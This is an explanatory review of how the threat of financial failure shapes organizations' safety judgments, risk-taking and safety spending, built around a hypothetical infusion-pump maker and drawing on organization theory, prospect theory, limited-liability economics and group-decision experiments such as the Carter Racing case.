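# How the threat of financial failure affects an organization's judgments about safety

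## What survival pressure is and where it can enter a safety decision

Organizations that build or run dangerous things, such as aircraft, medicines or hospital machines, must decide how much to test, how to interpret the results and when to wait. Some make these decisions while running out of money. Survival pressure, or existential financial pressure, is a realistic prospect that an organization will fail financially within the period its managers plan for. Economists, psychologists and accident investigators have studied its effects, mainly in aviation, medicine and finance. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, may also face it because some of them depend on investors' money.

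A hypothetical company makes an infusion pump, a bedside machine that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. It has no sales yet and spends $4 million a month, so its $36 million in cash will last nine months. It plans to launch the pump in five months and expects payments from hospitals to cover its costs from the sixth month on. Then its engineers put 600 pumps through a long test, and two stop pumping without sounding an alarm. The engineers want to redesign the alarm circuit and repeat the test, which would take three months.

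With the delay, the company would have $4 million left when the first payments arrived. Another month's delay would leave it with nothing, so it is under survival pressure. A large, profitable manufacturer with the same test result might miss its profit target for the year, and its managers might lose their bonuses, but nobody there would expect it to close. Organization theorists call such a target an aspiration level, the performance that decision-makers treat as the line between success and failure. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, distinguish it from the survival point, below which the organization ceases to exist. Managers can see a shortfall against a target as a "repairable gap". Large reserves lower the survival point, so a rich firm can disappoint its owners for years without coming near it.

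Competition is also distinct from survival pressure. A rival about to launch first can hurry a company with ten years of cash as easily as one with nine months. Competition can lead to survival pressure if lost sales eventually use up a company's reserves, but many races are between firms that will both survive.

Survival pressure is most easily confused with ordinary cost-cutting. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) describes work as having three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, past which accidents happen. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for ways to save effort, and together they move the work toward the limit of acceptable performance. This can happen even when a firm is not close to economic failure. Rasmussen counts Chernobyl among the accidents that followed such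 a drift under cost pressure, although it was a state power station that no creditor could have closed. (Rasmussen does not always separate the two pressures, and in one place refers to "short term financial and survival criteria" together.) Evidence that cost pressure harms safety is therefore not enough to show how survival pressure affects it.

### How a firm runs out of money

The pump maker's nine months are its runway, the time until cash runs out at the present rate of spending. Managers can extend it by cutting spending. Suppose that $2.5 million of the monthly $4 million is committed to rent, interest, and contracts that the company cannot leave quickly. If the company cut the other $1.5 million, its cash would last a little over fourteen months, but it would no longer be funding its test laboratory. Auditors expect savings of roughly this kind. Under *AS 2415*, a standard from the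 PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, an auditor who doubts a company's survival examines management's rescue plans, which may include plans "to postpone maintenance or research and development projects".

Debt shortens the time further. The pump maker owes a bank $20 million. Leverage is a firm's debt relative to its assets or equity. Equity is what the owners would keep after paying everything the firm owes. The company has $30 million of equity, so debt makes up 40% of its debt and equity together. The loan contract contains a covenant, a condition the borrower must meet, that requires the company to hold at least $10 million in cash. Cash never falls below $16 million on the original plan, but with the delay it drops below $10 million in the seventh month.

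Breaching a covenant is different from missing a payment, and it usually does not end in bankruptcy. Breaches are also common. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that between 10% and 20% of US nonfinancial firms reported one each year from 1996 to 2008. According to *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (2026), a breach shifts control rights to the creditors, who can demand repayment and so strongly influence what the company does next. If the bank demanded its $20 million in the seventh month, the pump maker would have about half of it, so the company has enough cash for the delay only if the bank does not demand repayment.

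Insolvency, default and bankruptcy are easy to confuse. Aleksandrenok's master's thesis on airlines, *Altman Z’’-score for predicting bankruptcy* (2026), uses insolvency to mean that a firm's liabilities exceed its assets and it cannot pay its debts when due, default to mean a missed loan payment, and bankruptcy to mean the court filing. A company that files for reorganization usually keeps control of its property, may keep operating, and may borrow again with the court's approval, according to the U.S. Courts guide *Chapter 11*. Delta Air Lines, for example, kept flying after it filed in 2005. An airline may even be under less survival pressure just after filing, when its creditors are held off, than in the month before.

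### How researchers measure distress

Researchers rarely see a company's cash forecasts, so they work from published accounts. They usually measure financial distress, which means difficulty in meeting debts and other fixed commitments, up to and including bankruptcy. The simplest indicators are operating cash flow (cash the business brings in minus cash spent running it), operating margin (operating profit as a share of sales) and interest coverage (operating profit divided by the interest due).

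These indicators can disagree. *50 Years of Altman Z-Score* (Altman, 2019) gives Standard & Poor's medians for US industrial companies by credit rating. BBB is the lowest broad class of investment grade, and CCC companies are close to default. The margin is profit before interest, tax and depreciation. The figures are for 2009 to 2011, except the CCC row, which is for 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Margin | Interest coverage | Free operating cash flow / debt | Debt / (debt + equity) |
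|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 19.7% | 5.9 | 19.0% | 43.5% |
| BB | 17.6% | 3.0 | 11.1% | 52.2% |
| B | 16.6% | 1.3 | 3.9% | 75.2% |
| CCC | not given | 0.4 | −3.6% | 98.9% |

The margin falls by three percentage points from BBB to B, while interest coverage falls by more than three-quarters. These companies differ mainly in their debt, which a study that relies on margins alone could easily miss. The pump maker's indicators conflict in another way. Its leverage of 40% is typical of a BBB company, but its interest coverage is −23 because it loses $46 million a year before paying $2 million in interest. It has no sales, so its margin can't be calculated.

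Bankruptcy scores combine several ratios into one number. Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published the best known, the Z-score, in 1968. Manufacturers that score below 1.8 fall in its "distress" zone and those above 2.99 in its "safe" zone. For companies outside manufacturing, airlines included, researchers often use a later version, which Aleksandrenok writes as

Z’’ = 6.56 X1 + 3.26 X2 + 6.72 X3 + 1.05 X4

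X1 is working capital (current assets minus current liabilities), X2 is retained earnings (the profits a firm has kept since its founding) and X3 is operating profit, each divided by total assets. X4 is equity divided by total liabilities. A score below 1.10 signals distress and a score above 2.60 safety. (Altman's slides add a constant of 3.25, so a score means little until one knows which version produced it.) Give the pump maker $60 million of assets, $30 million of working capital, $90 million of accumulated losses, and liabilities equal to its $30 million of equity. Then

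Z’’ = 6.56(0.50) + 3.26(−1.50) + 6.72(−0.77) + 1.05(1.00) ≈ −5.7

which is deep in the distress zone. If investors put in another $100 million tomorrow, the same formula would give about 6.1, with the losses unchanged. For a young company that lives from one funding round to the next, a score from last year's accounts may be badly out of date.

The scores also raise many false alarms. Aleksandrenok examined two years of accounts for each of 20 airlines that had filed for bankruptcy and 30 that had not. Z’’ put 37 of the 40 pre-bankruptcy years in the distress zone, but it also put 28 of the 60 other years there and only 15 in the safe zone. Airlines carry heavy debts and high fixed costs, so a low score partly reflects the industry rather than the condition of the particular airline. General Motors scored 0.96 on the original Z at the end of 2005, three and a half years before its bankruptcy,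 and 0.99 at the end of 2017, three years after Standard & Poor's had raised it to investment grade.

Auditors' warnings come closer to the definition of survival pressure, because they concern failure within a fixed period. *FASB Issues New Going Concern Standard* (2014), by the law firm WilmerHale, summarizes the US rule, under which there is "substantial doubt" about a company if it will probably be unable to meet its obligations within a year of issuing its accounts. The pump maker has nine months of cash, so it would have to explain how it could meet its obligations for the full year. It also shows two of the danger signs that the PCAOB's standard lists for auditors, recurring losses and dependence on a single project. Under the same PCAOB standard, readers should not take the absence of a warning as assurance that a company will survive.

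Distress and survival pressure can also occur separately. The pump maker is under survival pressure but not yet in distress, because it pays every bill on time. Large national airlines can be in distress without being under survival pressure. Aleksandrenok cites earlier research in which carriers such as Air France-KLM had negative scores for years but stayed in business with the help of government money. Financial ratios also don't measure what managers believed about their company's chances of survival.

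### The steps of a safety decision

The pump maker's rule, simplified, is to launch if its estimated failure rate is no higher than the limit it has set. A shortage of money can affect the estimate, the limit, or the work that produces the estimate and repairs the fault. A risk judgment is an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk-taking is choosing an option with more uncertain or more harmful possible outcomes, given an estimate of the risk. Safety spending is the money, staff and time used to prevent or detect harm. "Cutting corners" can describe a change in any of these, so the phrase explains little. The remedies also differ, since an outside reviewer may correct a biased estimate but cannot pay for a laboratory.

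The safety decision begins with what to test. Suppose one pump in 300 has the silent fault. The chance that a test of 600 pumps finds no failure is (1 − 1/300)^600, or about 13%. With 200 pumps it is 51%. A company that runs the smaller test to save money may therefore miss the fault, and its managers may launch in good faith. Their estimate is wrong because they cut safety spending, and they can reach it without wishful thinking or knowingly accepting more danger. Rasmussen writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and also that where a system has several backup defences, the loss of one has no immediate visible effect. A saving of this kind can therefore seem harmless for a long time.

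Next, someone has to interpret the results. Two failures in 600 is a rate of 0.33%, but with so few failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.2%, which leaves a lot of room for argument. A faulty power supply on the test bench may have stopped one of the pumps, and excluding that pump would halve the estimate. If the engineers believe this explanation more readily because the company needs to launch, survival pressure has changed their risk judgment. If they still believe the higher figure but report the lower one, only their report has changed, though an outsider sees the same number in both cases.

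Survival pressure can also affect the threshold for action. Suppose the company had set a limit of one silent failure per thousand pumps. If it raises the limit to five per thousand and launches, with its estimate still at 0.33% (3.3 per thousand), that is a clear case of risk-taking. Real thresholds are often less clear. Engineers commonly build in a safety factor, such as designing a beam for one and a half times the load they expect. The factor reflects both what they don't know about the load and how much safety they want. According to *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, such rules often make it hard to separate assessing a risk from managing it. If an engineer lowers the factor to 1.3, someone looking at the drawing can't tell whether the engineer learned more about the load or accepted more danger.

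A shortage of money can also change who makes the decision. In a comfortable company the chief engineer might decide. When cash is short, the decision may go to the chief executive or the board, and after a covenant breach the bank will want a say in any three-month delay. The threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts that threat centralizes control, narrows the information people use and leads them to favor familiar responses. A new decision-maker can reach a different decision even if nobody's estimate of the risk or tolerance for it has changed, and may also know less. Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster traces the capsizing to choices about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and berths, made by people in separate departments who could not see how their decisions combined.

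Last, the company has to decide whether to wait. A three-month delay costs $12 million, which is a third of the pump maker's cash but 5% of the cash of a company with $240 million. Even if both companies had the same estimate of the fault, the poorer one could take the risk of launching because waiting might put it out of business. Or it might want to wait but be unable to pay the engineers for three more months, in which case the obstacle is a lack of money for safety work. The pressure could also favor caution. A company with one product may not survive a recall, so its managers could reasonably decide that launching a faulty pump is the surest way to fail.

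The evidence covers some of these steps better than others. Theory can predict what a decision-maker would do under stated assumptions about estimates, preferences and resources, but it cannot establish which assumptions hold in a given firm. Experimenters can put people under threat at random and ask for their estimates separately from their choices, which makes experiments the cleanest way to tell risk judgment from risk-taking. However, the stakes are small and don't include the survival of a participant's employer. Statistical studies follow real companies and can count accidents, investments and sometimes safety spending, but they hardly ever include the managers' own estimates. Even a strong correlation between poor performance and risk-taking is ambiguous. *Organizational Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2008) showed that it can arise in a simple model in which organizations merely avoid activities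 that have gone badly before, with no change in their appetite for risk. Investigators of single cases can read the memos and question the people involved, so they sometimes learn what managers believed and who overruled whom. But they usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so they seldom examine companies that were nearly broke and delayed a launch anyway.

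## What theories of threat, loss and limited liability predict

With nine months of cash left, the pump maker's managers could become more or less willing to launch with a doubtful alarm circuit. Psychologists, organization theorists and economists have offered reasons for both. In some of their theories, the managers know less than they would in calmer times, while in others they know just as much but have different reasons to act on it.

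### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that a threat to vital interests affects individuals, groups and organizations in much the same way. They attend to fewer things and use fewer channels of information, and control shifts to fewer people at higher levels. These changes make the dominant response, the one they have practised most, more likely.

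Threat affects individuals, groups and organizations somewhat differently. An individual under stress notices a few cues and repeats a well-learned action. Members of a threatened group press one another to agree, ignore unusual solutions and play down dissenters' views, while the leader gains influence. Organizations go through what Staw and colleagues called a "mechanistic shift". *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999) describes this shift as centralizing control, conserving resources, restricting the flow of information and relying on familiar routines.

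At the pump maker, the chief executive might take the launch decision away from the chief engineer and ask for a one-page summary of the test. One page would be enough to report "two failures in 600" but not to include the argument about the faulty power supply. With so little information, the chief executive would do what the company did last time.

Whether rigidity makes a company safer depends on its existing routine. Rigidity protects patients if the company has always repeated failed tests, but it is reckless if the company has always shipped on the planned date and repaired faults later. Later writers often treat rigidity as a form of caution. Audia and Greve, for instance, describe an argument in which people who cannot think of risky alternatives become rigid and risk averse. That is reasonable for a shipyard deciding whether to expand a factory, where doing nothing new is the safe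 course, but a company with a dangerous routine takes a risk by continuing it.

Staw and colleagues described the effect of rigidity as two-edged, raising both an organization's chance of survival and its chance of extinction. A response that worked before may be exactly right when conditions change gradually, but when they change radically, old lessons no longer apply and rigidity makes the threat worse.

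Staw and colleagues also expected members to rally around their leaders if they blame the threat on an outside cause and expect to win. If members blame the group's own failings, or expect to lose, cohesion falls, dissent appears and control loosens. For example, if the pump maker's staff blame their trouble on a slump in hospital budgets, an engineer with doubts about the alarm may keep quiet out of loyalty. If the staff blame bad management, the same engineer may speak up, although some colleagues may already be leaving. Staw and colleagues used this idea to question the psychologist Irving Janis's account of groupthink, in which close-knit groups make poor decisions because members avoid disagreeing. Every case Janis used involved an external threat, so the threat could have led to the poor decisions.

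Staw and colleagues based these claims on a review of existing research and collected no new data. The evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers at the three levels also used "threat" and "control" in overlapping but different senses, and Staw and colleagues said this made their own conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Driskell and Salas, who later tested the hypothesis on groups, nevertheless call its claim about centralized control one of the most frequently cited in the organizational literature. After more than four decades of such work, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still ask researchers to clarify which kinds of threat produce rigid responses.

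Threat rigidity mainly predicts that an organization's judgment of a safety risk will be less well informed. It does not predict whether the organization will overestimate or underestimate the risk. The chief executive's one-page summary could make the pump look more dangerous than it is by leaving out the faulty power supply, or safer than it is by leaving out a third pump that stopped for a moment and restarted.

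### Prospect theory

In prospect theory, people's estimate of a risk stays the same, but the value they place on the outcomes changes. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect Theory* that people judge outcomes more as gains or losses from a reference point than by their final wealth. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss feels worse than going from a $1,100 loss to a $1,200 loss. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

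Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this by asking 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts. Their value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The exponent and the loss factor of 2.25 are medians from the 25 students. An exponent below 1 makes each additional dollar count for less than the one before.

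Suppose someone must choose between a sure loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is 50 either way. If we ignore how people weigh probabilities, the sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70, and the gamble has a value of half of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −65. The gamble is less bad, so the theory predicts that people will take it. For gains, it predicts that people will choose the sure option, because a sure gain of 50 has a value of about 31 and an even chance of winning 100 or nothing has a value of about 29.

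The pump maker faces a similar choice if its managers see the $12 million delay as a sure loss and a recall as a larger loss that may never come. Whether they see the delay as a loss depends on their reference point, which Kahneman and Tversky noted may be an aspiration or an expectation instead of what people currently have. They described someone who has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000. Someone who has accepted the loss sees both options as gains and tends to take the sure one. Someone who has not accepted it sees a sure loss of 1,000 against an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even, and is more likely to gamble. Managers who still see the original launch date as something they are entitled to are much like the person who has not accepted the loss. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that stating the choice in terms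 of final assets may be the most effective way to remove this tendency to gamble.

Most accidents, however, have a probability well below one half, and prospect theory predicts that people will tend to avoid such risks because they overweight small probabilities. With the 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a loss gets a decision weight of about 11%. A 5% chance of losing 100 then has a value of about −14, while a sure loss of 5 has a value of about −9, so people should prefer the sure loss. The students' answers fit this prediction. Their median answers equated a 5% chance of losing $100 with a sure loss of $8, but an even chance of losing $100 with a sure loss of only $42. Across all the gambles on losses, they chose the risky option 87% of the time when the probability of loss was at least one half, but only 20% of the time when it was 10% or less.

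Prospect theory predicts that a company in trouble will gamble with safety when a serious loss already looks likely, but will do something closer to buying insurance when the danger is remote. It makes no firm prediction for extremely small probabilities, because people may overweight them greatly or ignore them. Kahneman and Tversky said that decision weights, which reflect how much each possible outcome counts in a choice, do not measure belief. An engineer can believe that the chance of a recall is 5% and still act as if it were 11%, so a study of choices alone can't show that anyone's risk judgment has changed.

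In their theory, each additional loss hurts less than the one before "unless the larger loss is intolerable", and they thought that aversion to loss might rise sharply near a loss that would force someone to sell their house. A company's closure may be that kind of loss for its managers. *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* (Laughhunn, Payne and Crum, 1980), an early survey experiment, found that most managers sought risk when returns were below a target but that many became cautious once ruin was possible.

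### Aspiration levels and the survival point

Organization theorists reached a similar prediction by studying how firms look for solutions. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as bundles of routines that managers leave alone while performance meets an aspiration level, which they base on the firm's own past results or on comparable firms. When performance falls below that level, managers search for a remedy, starting close to the symptom and to current practice. If sales are down, for example, they look first at the sales department. If these remedies fail, they search more widely and consider larger changes, which are usually riskier.

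When simple remedies fail, managers also turn to the parts of the organization that are easiest to cut. These have slack (resources beyond what current operations need), have little internal power, or do work whose contribution to the firm's main goals is hard to calculate. Cyert and March had research departments in mind, but the description also fits a test laboratory well, because the accidents it prevents are hard to count. Their theory therefore explains how safety spending could fall even if nobody has decided to accept more danger. They also thought that people's hopes influence what they find when they search for a solution, so a manager looking for reasons to launch on time may come to believe the faulty power supply explains more than it does.

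This account has one reference point and predicts that firms take more risk the further they fall behind it. March and the management scholar Zur Shapira added a second. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they compared decision theorists' idea of risk with the findings of studies of executives. They concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability, and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance target they are focusing on. So if the pump maker's managers aren't using the failure rate, a better test that halves the uncertainty about it may not change their decision.

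*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) points out that managers in those interviews also thought risk-taking easier to justify both when a firm was missing its targets and when it had plenty of assets. These views are hard to combine, but March and Shapira's 1992 model allows for both. In the model, decision-makers attend to either the aspiration level or the survival point. When they focus on the aspiration level, they take more risk the further they are below it, but when they focus on the survival point, they take less risk the closer they are to it.

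Two managers with the same information and money can choose differently if one watches the aspiration level and the other watches the survival point. Suppose a firm has resources of 30, aspires to 100 and closes at zero. A careful plan will gain or lose 10, while a bold plan has an even chance of gaining 80 or losing 40. The manager watching the aspiration level will favor the bold plan, because only that plan can reach 100. The manager watching the survival point will favor the careful plan, because the bold one has an even chance of closing the firm. If the firm has 300 and aspires to 370, the conflict disappears, because the bold plan can still reach the target and no longer threatens survival.

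March and Shapira's model allows several rules for where managers focus their attention. Audia and Greve proposed that managers focus on either the firm's aspiration level or its survival point, whichever is closer. A poor firm would then become more cautious after a bad year, while a rich one would take more risks. Researchers have also manipulated attention in the laboratory. Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the model in four randomized studies.

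One complication in applying the model to a safety decision is that it treats caution as a way to survive, but a company that loses money every month has no safe option. Suppose the firm with resources of 30 must also pay a bill of 45 at the end of the year. The careful plan leaves it with at most 40, so it is certain to close. The bold plan gives it an even chance of having 110, so a manager who cares only about survival will choose the bold plan. The pump maker falls between these cases because it can afford one three-month delay but not a fourth month.

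In this literature, "risk" nearly always means financial risk. Managers focused on the survival point will want to save cash, including what they spend on a test laboratory. They may cancel an expansion, cut the test from 600 pumps to 200 and think of both as prudence. Both decisions reduce the firm's financial risk, but the smaller test makes the pump more dangerous. Evidence that threatened firms invest less in new factories therefore doesn't show that their factories are safer.

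### Limited liability and the people who bear the losses

Economists can predict more danger without assuming any change in psychology. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Once a company is nearly worthless to them, they have little left to lose. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed how this affects the relationship between owners and lenders. Risk-shifting means taking gambles whose gains go to owners while creditors or outsiders bear much of the loss. It is also called gambling for resurrection, especially when a failing bank does it.

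Suppose a firm has assets of $22 million and owes a bank $20 million, due in a year. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $12 million or losing $16 million, an average loss of $2 million. If it declines, the bank gets its $20 million and the owners keep $2 million. If it accepts, the firm ends up with either $34 million or $6 million. The owners then get $14 million or nothing, an average of $7 million, and the bank gets $20 million or $6 million, an average of $13 million. On average, the gamble leaves the owners $5 million better off and the bank $7 million worse off.

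If the same firm had assets of $60 million, the bank would get its money either way. The owners would bear the whole $2 million average loss, so they would turn the gamble down.

Lenders know this, so they charge more interest or write covenants into the loan. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owners end up paying for the temptation in advance. The protection is imperfect because a loan contract can't list every decision that might make a product more dangerous. Debt can also discourage safety spending directly, through an effect that the finance scholar Stewart Myers described in 1977. If a firm owes $20 million and has assets of $18 million, its owners gain nothing by putting in $1 million to prevent a $1.5 million loss, because the bank would get all the benefit.

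Unlike a bank, patients who depend on a pump can't protect themselves by raising the price in a contract. Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, analyzed this kind of problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million redesign would cut its probability from 0.5% to 0.1%. The redesign is worth doing because it prevents $4 million of expected harm. But a firm with $30 million in assets can lose only that amount, so the redesign reduces its expected loss by just $120,000. If courts hold firms liable for every accident they cause, the redesign pays only for a firm with at least $500 million in assets. If courts excuse firms that took reasonable care, and the redesign counts as reasonable care, the threshold falls to $400 million, because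 the firm then escapes liability altogether. Shavell also showed that judgment-proof firms have too little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would pay for harm they could otherwise leave to the victims.

A firm can be judgment-proof even when its survival isn't threatened. A profitable company worth $300 million would also skip the redesign if it considered only its liability. Losses make the problem worse because they leave a firm with less to lose in a judgment.

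Future profits and reputation counteract both incentives. If the firm with $30 million of assets expects to earn $30 million a year indefinitely, those earnings are worth $600 million today at an interest rate of 5%. An accident that closed the firm would cost its owners $630 million, and avoiding it would be worth about $2.5 million, so they would pay for the redesign. (Banking economists call the value of these future profits charter value and use it to explain why some banks with insured deposits behave carefully.) But if, for reasons unrelated to safety, the firm has only a 40% chance of surviving the year, its owners have about $250 million to lose on average, and the redesign is worth only about $1 million to them. A good reputation is likewise worth most to a firm that expects to survive. Survival pressure therefore weakens the owners' main private reason to be careful.

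### A launch-or-delay calculation

A company deciding whether to launch or wait faces these incentives together. It can release a product now, with accident probability p, or delay it and cut that probability to p/5. Afterwards it learns whether investors will fund it. Funding and accidents are independent. The owners get 100 if the company is funded and has no accident, and nothing otherwise.

Let f be the chance of funding if the company launches now and g the chance if it waits. The owners' average payoffs are

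launch now: 100 × f × (1 − p)

wait: 100 × g × (1 − p/5)

They gain by launching whenever p is below

(f − g) / (f − g/5)

A struggling company has a 0.8 chance of funding if it launches and 0.4 if it waits. Its threshold accident probability is 0.4/0.72, or about 56%. A healthy company has a 0.99 chance if it launches and 0.98 if it waits, which gives a threshold of about 1.3%. Suppose engineers at both companies put the accident probability at 5%. The struggling company's owners get 76 on average by launching and 39.6 by waiting, so they launch. The healthy company's owners get about 94 by launching and 97 by waiting, so they wait.

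The estimate of p is still 5% in both companies, and nobody has hidden a test result or deceived themselves. An outside expert who checked the struggling company's figures would find no errors.

Now suppose that an accident also costs outsiders 1,000, and that the decision-maker counts this in full. Launching adds 0.8 × p × 1,000 to the expected harm, and the threshold becomes

100 × (f − g) / (100f − 20g + 800)

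| Company | Funded if it launches | Funded if it waits | Owners launch if p is below | Threshold with outsiders' losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 0.80 | 0.40 | 56% | 4.6% |
| Healthy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.3% | 0.11% |

When p is between 4.6% and 56%, the struggling company's owners gain by launching, although everyone together would do better if they waited. At 5%, waiting is only slightly better for everyone together, so managers would have to count at least 91% of the outsiders' losses to prefer it. At 10%, counting 41% would be enough. Managers with some concern for patients might therefore wait when the danger is large but launch when it is moderate.

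Even with all the harm counted, the struggling company's threshold is about 40 times the healthy company's. A delay puts more at stake for the struggling company, so this part of the difference is not selfishness if the company's survival is worth 100 to society as well as to its owners. Often its survival is worth less to society. If a competitor would sell hospitals an equally good pump, the public loses little when the company closes, and the proper threshold is lower.

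The result depends on how much a delay changes the chance of funding, and hardly at all on how weak the company is. If the chance is 0.4 whether or not the company launches now, its owners do best to wait at any p above zero. If the company cannot pay its staff through the delay, it has no chance of funding unless it launches now, so its owners gain by launching at any p below 1. In that case, a bridging loan might change the decision where arguments about the test results would not.

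If investors preferred to fund a company that had repeated its test, waiting would raise the chance of funding, so the owners would want to delay. The calculation also leaves out managers' own interests. Managers may lose their jobs if funding fails, which pushes them toward launching, but unlike shareholders with many other investments, they may also face prosecution or disgrace after an accident.

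### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree most about risk-taking. The table gives their predictions for a firm whose finances are worsening. Where a theory was not written about safety, the entry is an inference from its argument.

| Theory | Risk judgment | Risk-taking | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | Less informed; may err either way | Follows habit, cautious or reckless | Familiar checks stay; new work suffers as the firm conserves resources |
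| Prospect theory | No change | More when large losses are likely; less when they are unlikely or ruinous | Less if it means a sure loss now; more against a remote danger |
| Problem-driven search (Cyert and March) | May become too hopeful | More, the further below the aspiration level | Less where the safety staff have little power |
| Shifting attention (March and Shapira) | No change, but managers may ignore it | More if they watch the aspiration level; less if they watch the survival point | No direct prediction; saving cash may cut it |
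| Risk-shifting | No change | More as owners have less to lose | Less if creditors get the benefit |
| Judgment-proof problem | No change | More as assets shrink relative to possible harm | Less |
| Reputation and future profits | No change | Less while survival is likely; the restraint fades as failure nears | More while survival is likely |

Wiseman and Bromiley (1996) observed in *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations* that scholars of organizational decline expected failing firms to drop their riskier activities, while scholars of risk expected them to take more risks than other firms.

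George and colleagues tried to reconcile prospect theory with threat rigidity by arguing that the first applies when a firm may lose resources, such as money, and the second when it may lose control over events. A firm facing a loss of resources would therefore try something new and risky, while one facing a loss of control would keep to established practice. Managers do seem to distinguish the two threats, since their perceptions of them correlated at only 0.50 to 0.56 in earlier studies. But survival pressure usually involves both. The pump maker is losing cash, and breaching a covenant would give its bank much of the control. George and colleagues predicted that firms unsure which kind of threat they face would mix real and symbolic actions to fit both interpretations. A company might, for instance, announce a safety review and keep its launch date.

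Their reconciliation does not cover firms on the edge of closure, where the theories conflict most. Managers who focus on the survival point are predicted to be most careful there, while owners protected by limited liability are predicted to be least careful because they have almost nothing left to lose. Both predictions could hold in the same company if its managers fear for their jobs and its owners have spread their money over many others. The outcome would then depend on who makes the decision. The theories also differ in their predictions about rare disasters. People who overweight small probabilities will pay more than the expected loss to prevent one, whereas a judgment-proof firm will pay less.

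## Experiments that put people and groups under threat or loss

Staw and colleagues had only reviewed existing research, so others later tested threat rigidity in the laboratory.

### Groups under threat

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly ran an early test with business students, who managed simulated companies in a game called Tycoon. In *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (1985), they reported that threatened groups used less information, as the hypothesis predicts, but that control did not pass to fewer people.

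A firm running out of cash usually faces uncertainty as well as threat, and either could lead it to centralize decisions. A chief executive might take over a launch decision because the company may close, or because the engineers can't agree on what a test means. Argote, Turner and Fichman (1989), in *To centralize or not to centralize*, therefore examined uncertainty and threat as separate influences on a group's structure and performance.

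Leaders also need not stop listening when they centralize control. In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) found that stress made both leaders and ordinary members more receptive to information from others. The threat-rigidity hypothesis is consistent with members deferring to their leader, but not with leaders paying more attention to their members. At the pump maker, a chief executive who took over the launch decision might question the engineers more closely than before.

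Other experiments tested how well groups make decisions. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) threatened the self-esteem of some groups and used group labels to make some more cohesive. Groups that received both treatments made poor decisions. In a later experiment, the researchers gave some groups under both treatments an excuse for doing badly, and those groups made better decisions. This suggests that part of the harm came from members protecting their image. Managers who have promised investors a launch date also have an image to protect, but they risk losing their company as well.

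Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, ran a simulation in which groups competed over scarce resources, which is closer to an economic threat. Groups that reported large increases in threat became worse at solving problems, whether or not they also became more cohesive. However, this is a correlation, and groups may have felt more threatened because they were solving problems badly.

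These experiments give more support to the idea that threat worsens group decisions than to the idea that it concentrates control. They provide little evidence about whether a threatened group would underestimate or exaggerate a danger.

### A racing team short of money

Sitkin and Weingart (1995), in *Determinants of risky decision-making behavior*, studied a decision much closer to the pump maker's. They used Carter Racing, a teaching exercise in which a racing team must decide whether to enter a race despite a series of engine failures. The figures below come from a later version of the exercise in *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021).

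The team's engine has failed in 7 of its 24 races this season, and the car has finished in the top five in 12. The two owners have put everything they own into the business. They were $50,000 in debt after the last race, then received $40,000 from a tire company and paid a $15,000 entry fee, so they now owe $25,000. If they withdraw, they will get half the fee back but must return $25,000 to the tire company, which leaves them $42,500 in debt. If they race and finish in the top five, they can expect a tire sponsorship worth $1 million a year. If the engine fails on national television, they will lose that sponsorship and a $500,000 oil contract that they say they cannot do without.

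Withdrawing from the race is a sure loss, while racing could either rescue the team or ruin it. Prospect theory predicts that many people would race. March and Shapira's model predicts that the choice depends on whether the owners are thinking about the sponsorship or about the team's closure.

The owners also have to judge a technical dispute. The engine mechanic suspects that cold weather damages a gasket. It is 40°F on the morning of the race. The chief mechanic disagrees because the seven failures occurred across the whole range of temperatures and show no correlation with temperature. But no earlier race took place below 53°F, so the data don't show what happens at 40°F. The spread of the failures is also weak evidence unless it is compared with the races that had no failures. If three of the seven failures came in the only three cool races and the other four in 21 warmer ones, the failures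 would be spread across the range, yet the failure rate would be 100% in cool weather and 19% in warm weather.

(The exercise is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986. Players usually learn this only after they have decided.)

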